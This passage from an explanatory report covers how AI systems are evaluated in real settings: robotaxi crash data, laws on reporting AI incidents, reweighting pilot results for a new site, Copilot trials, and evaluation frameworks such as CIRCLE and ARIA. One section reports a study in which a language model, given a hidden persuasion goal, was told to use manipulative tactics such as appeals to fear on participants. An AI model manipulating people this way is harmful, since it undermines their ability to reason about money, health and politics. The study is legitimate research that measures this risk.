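Both comparisons leave out freeways and cover cities with little or no snow. Neither covers Waymo's rivals, most of which do not publish enough mileage data. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that IIHS concluded the federal monitoring system is inadequate for a large expansion of automated vehicles. IIHS researchers also consider reading every account by hand unsustainable as the number of crashes grows.

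### Compliance data used as evaluation

The work needed to make these comparisons shows that mandatory reports are far from being a safety rating. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often overlook the difference. Their clearest example is California's disengagement reports, in which companies listed each time a test car's automation stopped driving or a person took over. A company could have fewer disengagements because it tested on quiet roads, but journalists and investors could easily read the lower count as safer driving. The state never designed the reports for ranking companies.

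Lin and colleagues describe five ways in which data and a claim can fail to match:

- Construct: the event counted is not the quality claimed, such as treating disengagements as danger.
- Exposure: nobody knows how many opportunities for failure there were.
- Domain: the system worked in easier or different conditions from those in the claim.
- Capture: companies detect, define or record events differently.
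- Governance: the people with the best data also have an interest in the result.

One proposal is for evaluators to write an evaluation contract, which states the claim first and then specifies what data would support it. For example, a hospital might want to claim that its chatbot gives dangerous advice less often than nurses on the telephone. If it saves every chatbot conversation but does not record calls, a count of known mistakes would favour the nurses. To compare them fairly, the hospital has to start recording a sample of calls before it introduces the chatbot, because it cannot recover unrecorded calls later.

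They argue for the contract but have not tested it on a real evaluation. A list of mismatches doesn't show how much each one matters, and because nearly every comparison has some, a critic could use the list to dismiss nearly any comparison. A better approach, suggested by the Waymo studies, is to estimate how much each mismatch could change the result. Without the correction for unreported injuries, an 82% reduction becomes 74%, which is still large, but a 10% reduction might disappear.

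Governance is harder to fix because Waymo has better data on its crashes than any outsider, so excluding the company would make the evaluation worse. Lin and colleagues recommend openness about methods and independent replication where possible. Regulators could go further by requiring every robotaxi company to publish its mileage by city and road type, so that researchers no longer depend on companies to share it voluntarily.

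### Legal duties to report

Three recent laws require AI companies to report certain incidents to governments.

| Law | Who must report | Usual deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most capable models | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days | Originally August 2026 |

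The European date is less firm than the others. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so postponing the rules that define them would in practice delay reporting too. Article 73 also sets shorter deadlines for reporting the worst events, including ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

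The American laws cover a narrow range of incidents. SB 53 deals with "critical safety incidents", such as catastrophic harm or an injury caused by loss of control over a model. New York's law has a similar focus. If the hospital's chatbot wrongly reassures a patient who then develops sepsis, neither law is likely to require a report. The European law covers serious harm to a person's health, which is much closer to the hospital's case. But if the AI system is itself a medical device, Article 73 leaves most reporting to the existing device rules.

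Short deadlines also limit what a report can contain, because within 72 hours a developer may know what happened but not why. The NTSB, for example, took 20 months to investigate the Uber crash. A regulator that wants to learn about causes needs to ask for a second report later. A draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asked companies for both the chain of events and an analysis of its root causes, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

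### Confidential or public

People may hide their mistakes if reporting them could get them fired or sued. To address this in aviation, NASA, the American space agency, has run a confidential reporting system since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others describe errors and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the reports. A pilot who broke a rule by accident can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days.

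The hospital could learn a lot from a similar arrangement. A nurse who nearly sent a dangerous draft to a patient can best explain why it looked acceptable, but may keep quiet if the ward manager will see the report. Near misses are also more common than injuries, so they give the hospital more chances to find a fault before it hurts someone.

When incident reports are confidential, patients cannot use suppliers' failures to choose a safer product, and researchers cannot check whether a company fixed a problem. Removing names and places may also remove the details needed to recognise that two hospitals have the same fault. SB 53 exempts companies' reports from California's public-records law but requires the state to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. With only a few developers and few qualifying incidents, these summaries may have to be very vague to protect anyone's identity.

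The aviation example also gives limited support for secrecy, because confidential reports are only part of the system. The NTSB investigates serious accidents separately and publishes its findings with the companies' names. AI regulators could do the same, keeping reports of near misses confidential and publishing investigations of serious harm. A company shouldn't be able to keep a death secret by reporting it confidentially.

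## Whether findings from one setting hold in another

Suppose the hospital's trial shows that its chatbot helps surgical patients make better decisions at home, and a smaller hospital in another region wants to buy the same product. The trial describes only the first hospital's patients. Whether its result also holds at the second depends on how far the two places differ in five respects:

- System version: the model, its instructions, the documents it searches and its filters.
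- Users: their age, skill, language and health.
- Tasks: what users ask for, and how hard their questions are.
- Surrounding process: who checks the replies, how quickly a nurse can take over, and how much training staff get.
- Alternative to AI: what people would use if they did not have the system.

A tool's benefit depends on what it replaces, which is easy to overlook when applying findings from one setting to another. Suppose patients who use a chatbot make the right decision 80% of the time at each of two hospitals. The first hospital used to give out a leaflet, and patients who had it were right 60% of the time, so the chatbot brought a gain of 20 percentage points. The second hospital already has a nurse on the telephone day and night, and its patients are right 85% of the time, so replacing the nurse with the chatbot would bring a loss of 5 points.

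No two hospitals match in every respect, so a buyer has to work out which differences could change the result, and by how much.

### Reweighting by type of user

If the mix of users is the main difference, the buyer can adjust for it with a short calculation:

effect in new setting = sum over user types of (effect for that type × that type's share in the new setting)

Suppose a pilot finds that an AI tool lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points among experts and raises it by 5 points among novices. Experts made up 80% of the pilot's users, so the overall error rate fell by (10 × 0.8) − (5 × 0.2) = 7 points. At a site with 30% experts, the same effects would raise the error rate by half a point, since (10 × 0.3) − (5 × 0.7) = −0.5. With these effects, the tool lowers the overall error rate only if more than a third of users are experts.

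The second estimate is also much less certain than the first. Suppose the pilot covered 1,000 cases, half of them with AI, and both groups of staff made errors in 30% of cases without it. The pilot's gain of 7 points has a margin of error of about 5 points. But only 200 of the cases involved novices, who get most of the weight in the estimate for the new site, so the margin there is about 9 points. The true effect at the new site could range from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 9. Organisers who expect other sites to use their pilot's results should therefore recruit more novices than their own staff mix would suggest.

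### How the assumptions fail

The formula needs an effect for each type of user, but many studies report only an average. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an experiment that gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI assistant on WhatsApp and found no significant effect on average. The researchers then did an exploratory analysis of the chats and concluded that the assistant's value depended heavily on the owner's skill. If that is right, an average near zero would be badly wrong for a programme that serves only skilled owners.

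Reweighting can adjust only for recorded traits, as with HUMAINE's weighted votes. A pilot that recorded its users' politics but not their age could adjust for politics when the results depended on age.

The tool's effect on each type of user must also stay the same, and changing the mix of users can alter it. Novices in the pilot worked among experts who caught some of their mistakes. At a site with few experts, the tool might add 12 points to novices' errors instead of 5, for an overall loss of 5.4 points. The formula doesn't account for this because it treats each person's result as independent of their colleagues.

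Finally, every type of user has to appear in the pilot. Suppose the new site has 30% experts, 50% novices and 20% staff who work through an interpreter, and the pilot included nobody who worked through an interpreter. The experts and novices together add half a point to the overall effect. If the effect on the interpreter group could be anything from a loss of 20 points to a gain of 10, the overall effect lies between a loss of 3.5 points and a gain of 2.5. Reporting this range is more honest than leaving the group out, and the site can use it to decide whom to test first.

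### One product at 66 firms

A trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot shows how much the use of one product can vary from place to place. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Each firm gave Copilot to a random half of its participants for six months, and Microsoft's software recorded how they spent their time.

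Workers with Copilot used it in an average of 6.3% of weeks at the firm with the lowest use and 75% at the firm with the highest. Chance cannot explain a gap this wide, because each firm was meant to have at least 50 people with Copilot, enough to estimate its average to within about 8 points. All 66 firms had volunteered to try Copilot early, so use might vary even more in a sample that included reluctant firms.

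The differences would have been hard to predict from the traits normally used in reweighting. Workers' earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained about 12% of the variation in their use of Copilot, while their firm explained 26%. Industry explained less than a fifth as much as the firm. Dillon and colleagues suspect that training and management account for some of the gap, but they had no data on either.

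Differences in use change the benefit. Workers offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email than the control group. The estimated saving was 3.6 hours for those who used it in at least half the weeks. If regular users save the same amount everywhere, a firm where 10% of staff become regular users would save about 20 minutes per employee a week, and one where 70% do would save two and a half hours. Like Google's estimate for pupils who completed 12 hours, the 3.6-hour figure is probably too high, because it assumes that lighter use saves no time.

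Averages across firms can also hide opposite results. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports that, of the 56 firms it covers, equal numbers had significant rises and significant falls in meeting time. If Copilot had no effect at any of them, chance would still produce one or two of each, so a few such firms would mean little. A larger number would suggest that firms were using the same product to do different things.

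Accuracy also varies between hospitals. Epic's second sepsis model ranked patients most accurately at the two health systems where most sepsis began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues think cases that start later in a hospital stay are harder to predict. Some systems, however, remain accurate when the setting changes. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared departments within one hospital and found that scores based on fixed rules became less accurate in some of them, while the accuracy of machine-learning models varied less.

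### When the version changes

A hospital's findings about an AI system may no longer apply after the supplier replaces the model, even if nothing else has changed. Repeating every study after every update would be impractical, but the hospital can identify which step of the process each finding depends on and repeat only the studies that the update could affect.

Findings about how people use a product usually stay valid longer than measurements of its error rate, but a change of model can affect both. If the new model writes replies twice as long, nurses will need more time to check each one. If the supplier changes only the app, the replies may be just as accurate, but more or fewer patients may finish a conversation.

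To compare the replies themselves, the hospital can keep 300 past questions and run them through both versions. Suppose the new version corrects 12 replies that the old one got wrong, and gets 5 wrong that the old one got right. The net gain is 7 replies, but a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven if the versions were equally good. Nurses should still read the five new mistakes. If all five concern drug doses, the hospital has a reason to delay the update regardless of the net gain.

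This check works only if the hospital knows that the system has changed. Its contract should require the supplier to announce updates, and its logs should record which version produced each reply. Otherwise a three-month study may average results from two versions without anyone noticing.

### Mechanisms and numbers

In Bean's experiment on medical advice, fewer than 34.5% of chatbot users named a relevant condition, partly because they left out key facts. People using a chatbot for tenants or taxpayers could easily leave out key facts too, but the 34.5% figure would not apply to them.

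A mechanism operates only where the conditions that produce it are present. A tax chatbot that already has the user's income records does not depend on the user to mention them. A chatbot that asks about each symptom in turn also depends much less on what the user thinks to mention. So the second hospital should check whether its patients have to decide for themselves what to say, which it can do by reading 30 conversations.

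The Copilot trial also suggests a reason why effects may differ between settings. Workers used Copilot most in Teams, Microsoft's software for video meetings, yet their time in meetings did not change significantly, while their time on email fell. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle email alone, but need their colleagues' agreement to change a meeting. Alternatively, better meeting summaries may have made meetings more useful, so people did not want to cut them. However, the kinds of meeting people attended changed little, which counts against this explanation.

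If coordination is the obstacle, the effect on meetings should be larger where more colleagues have Copilot. The trial found no significant difference, but the test was weak. Even in the half of the sample where more colleagues had Copilot, only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had it on average. The trial therefore provides little evidence about firms that give Copilot to everyone. If coordination is the obstacle, we should expect larger changes at those firms, but we can't tell how large.

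Knowing the mechanism behind a finding can help people at a new site decide what to look for, but a decision about money or safety usually requires measurements from that site too. Mechanisms are also easy to invent after seeing the results. A mechanism becomes more believable when people use it to correctly predict a result that nobody has yet seen, such as fewer symptoms going unreported after a chatbot starts asking about fever.

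### Persuasion in finance, politics and health

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested directly whether a finding about one subject holds for others. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, they report nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. They define manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason.

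Participants rated their view on a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. Some then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while the control group read cards that argued for one side. The model always had a hidden goal of persuading the participant. For one group, its instructions also called for manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear. Afterwards participants rated their view again and decided whether to act on it, for instance by giving up part of their bonus.

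Compared with the cards, the model changed people's views and actions most in finance, less in public policy and least in health. On one measure in health it did worse than the cards. When the model had no instruction to manipulate, people who already leaned towards its side were less likely to strengthen that view than people who read the cards. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a result in one of these domains poorly predicts results in the others.

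The ranking of the three domains is less certain, because the cards differed too. The health cards were supposed reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive. Suppose the model changes 30% of people's minds in both finance and health, while the cards change 15% in finance and 28% in health. The model would appear powerful in finance and almost harmless in health, although it persuaded the same share of people in both. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, perhaps because of its safety training, so the difference in cards may explain only part of the gap.

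Results also differed by country. India differed significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while most comparisons between the UK and the US showed no significant difference. However, these tests combined people from different conditions within each country, so they do not show whether the model affected participants in India more or less than the cards did. Participants in India may have been more willing to give up a bonus in every condition.

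The study also casts doubt on the idea that a model that uses more manipulative tactics will change more minds. In the policy experiments, the model used such tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when not, but it was about equally persuasive in both cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief. A developer that counted manipulative phrases in one country and used the count to measure danger everywhere would be assuming a link between those phrases and persuasion that did not hold even within the study.

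### Context specification and CIRCLE

Much of the difficulty in reusing local evidence comes from missing information. If a hospital reports an average effect but not which version of the AI system it used, its mix of patients or what it used before, other hospitals can't adjust the result for their own setting. Several groups have proposed standard ways to plan and record local studies.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a step that comes before choosing measures. Evaluators ask the people who will use, manage or be affected by a system what matters to them, and turn vague concerns into named, observable qualities. In the paper's example, a railway operator plans to use AI to rank job applicants. Staff worry about relying on it too much, so the evaluators name the quality "over-reliance" and suggest recording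 how often recruiters override the ranking and whether they read the AI's summary before reading the application.

The resulting document, called a context brief, also lists "linking mechanisms", which are plausible ways the system's behaviour could lead to an outcome. At the railway, for example, recruiters short of time might simply accept the top-ranked candidates. Writing this down helps another employer judge whether the finding applies to its own recruiters, who may have more time.

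*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) presents a six-stage framework of the same name as a way to get evidence "comparable across sites yet sensitive to local context". The first stage produces the context brief.

| Stage | Work | Document produced |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Find out what matters to people in the setting | Context brief |
| Identify | Choose methods and observable signs | Evaluation design plan |
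| Represent | Run the tests with suitable participants | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Connect the results to the original concerns | Findings synthesis report |
| Learn | Explain the results to those who must decide | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Watch for changes in the system and its use | Continuous monitoring plan |

Comparability would come mainly from shared definitions and scoring rules. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, works through the second stage for a school that uses AI to write quizzes. Evaluators would fill in yes-or-no items, such as whether a student asked the AI if their answers were correct. Because every classroom would use the same items, researchers could add up the results.

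Yes-or-no answers are easy to add up, but the same answer can cover opposite behaviours. A student who asks whether an answer is correct may be sensibly checking a doubtful one, or may have stopped thinking independently. Briggs and colleagues recognise this difference and would have evaluators read the surrounding messages, but a total across 50 classrooms would hide it unless the scoring rules counted the two cases separately.

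### FRAME and TEVV-Athlon

CIRCLE and context specification come from the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a group based at Virginia State University. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes two services FRAME plans to offer. The first is a testing sandbox, in which large panels would work through realistic tasks online with commercial AI products. Panel members would report when they adapted an answer, worked around a problem or gave up. Scripted conversations on the same tasks would show how the product behaves without real users.

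A metrics hub would then turn these records into indicators that organisations could compare. The six families of indicators cover how much people use a system, how they work with it, how well it serves different groups, early signs of harm, value to the organisation, and wider effects on society. Organisations could commission panels of nurses or civil servants without handing over their own data.

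Sharing a sandbox would spare each hospital the cost of building one. But a panel of nurses at home works under different conditions from nurses on a hospital night shift. FRAME would recreate an organisation's workflow from a description, so it could miss whatever the description leaves out, such as an app that logs people out after five minutes. Its results would need checking against at least a few real workplaces.

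NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft published in August, standardises less. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft proposes a four-stage method with which each organisation designs its own assessment. In that assessment, Events and Tools produce data on Blocks, which relate to the qualities the organisation wants to measure. Two hospitals could follow the method and end up with different tests, so it would make their reasoning easier to compare but not necessarily their results.

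### What people have tried

Most of these proposals still rest on invented or illustrative cases.

| Proposal | What sites would share | Case so far |
|---|---|---|
| Context specification | A way to define what matters | Hypothetical railway operator |
| CIRCLE | Six stages and their documents | Illustrative school |
| FRAME | Tasks, panels and indicators | Illustrative transport company |
| TEVV-Athlon | A method for designing assessments | Example built for the draft |
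| ARIA | Three kinds of test and a scoring method | Pilot with seven applications |

NIST's ARIA pilot exposed problems with scoring that would have been hard to foresee without running it, but its scores were not comparable across its three scenarios.

Many of the methods, including interviews and field tests, have long records, but no one has tested whether combining them in this way makes findings from different sites comparable. Holmes and colleagues say that their method still needs trying in real deployments, under real limits on time, staff and money. Reva Schwartz co-wrote the papers on context specification, CIRCLE and FRAME and also worked on the plan for ARIA, so these proposals are not independent endorsements of one another.

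A fairly easy test would be to have two teams independently write context briefs for the same hospital and then compare them. If one team names over-reliance as the main concern and the other names waiting times, the briefs depend heavily on who writes them. A harder test would be to use findings from five hospitals to predict the result at a sixth, and check whether the prediction is more accurate than a plain average of the five.

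### Common measures and local ones

These proposals stem from a dispute about how much sites should standardize their measures. Schwartz and Waters argue that local studies are detailed but scattered, and that leaders cannot learn much from a hundred pilots that each define success differently. Shared measures also make it harder for a supplier or manager to pick whichever measure makes the system look good.

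Others doubt that a shared measure can mean the same thing in different settings. In a draft account of its work on AI measurement, NIST says it does not believe a single meaningful evaluation or metric is possible, because there are so many applications, settings and properties to measure. Doshi-Velez and Glassman's argument for letting users judge AI on their own tasks supports this doubt, since two doctors may need different summaries of the same record.

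The disagreement is partly about whether equal numbers have equal consequences. Suppose two hospitals' chatbots each send 10% of patients to the emergency department needlessly. A needless visit may take a city patient two hours, while a patient in a remote valley may need a whole day and a borrowed car. A league table would rank the chatbots as equal, although rural patients have far more reason to object. Schwartz and Waters make a similar complaint about benchmarks, asking what an "11% hallucination rate" is 11% of, and for whom. The same question will apply to FRAME's own indicators.

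ARIA's scoring method offers a compromise because two hospitals could share its detailed scores but combine them differently. NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx* describes the output as a tree of scores, "not a single real-valued score", with each level summarising the more detailed one below. But the pilot's trees still had an overall score at the top, and busy readers will probably quote it.

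The reweighting formula suggests that another hospital can use a result most easily if it comes with the effect for each type of patient, the number of patients of each type, the system version and the alternative it was compared with. A few outcomes, such as infections the chatbot missed, need the same definition at every hospital. Each hospital can then decide how much a missed infection matters compared with a needless journey, and add measures that concern only its own patients. Estimating effects for each type of patient takes a larger study than estimating an average, so this approach costs more.

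### When two findings conflict

Findings that seem to contradict each other often answer different questions. Before choosing between them, a reader should check whether the sources measured the same outcome, in similar people, with the same version of the system.

Studies can use the same name for different outcomes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* tested one model in one health system and found that its accuracy and warning time varied substantially with the definition of sepsis. Two hospitals that define sepsis differently could therefore publish very different but correct figures for this model.

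All three checks apply to the evidence on Copilot. British civil servants estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day across all their work. In Dillon's trial, Microsoft's software measured time spent on email, and the saving was 1.3 hours a week, or about 15 minutes a day. The two groups also worked for different kinds of employer, and the trial began a year earlier, when Copilot was new. The two figures therefore neither confirm nor refute each other. Similarly, the three trials of AI tutors differed in their pupils, tests and software, so their unequal effects do not contradict each other.

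The treatment may also differ between studies. Akbulut and colleagues describe differing results on whether AI is more persuasive when it tailors messages to the reader. One study found a significant advantage and another found only a small one. The studies defined tailoring differently, which may account for some of the gap.

Even if the outcome, people and version match, two findings can differ by chance. Suppose one hospital finds that its chatbot cut calls by 10%, give or take 6 points, and another finds a cut of 2%, also give or take 6. The difference is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5, so the true effects could be identical. A newspaper might still report that the chatbot works in one hospital and fails in the other, because only the first result is statistically significant.

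Suppliers can use these checks as an excuse for a bad result, because no two studies are exactly alike and there is always some difference to blame. The supplier should have to say what its explanation predicts. If it blames the second hospital's older patients, the chatbot should also have done less for older patients at the first hospital, which can check this in its existing data. If age made no difference there, the two hospitals could agree on a definition of a call and each recount a month of calls.
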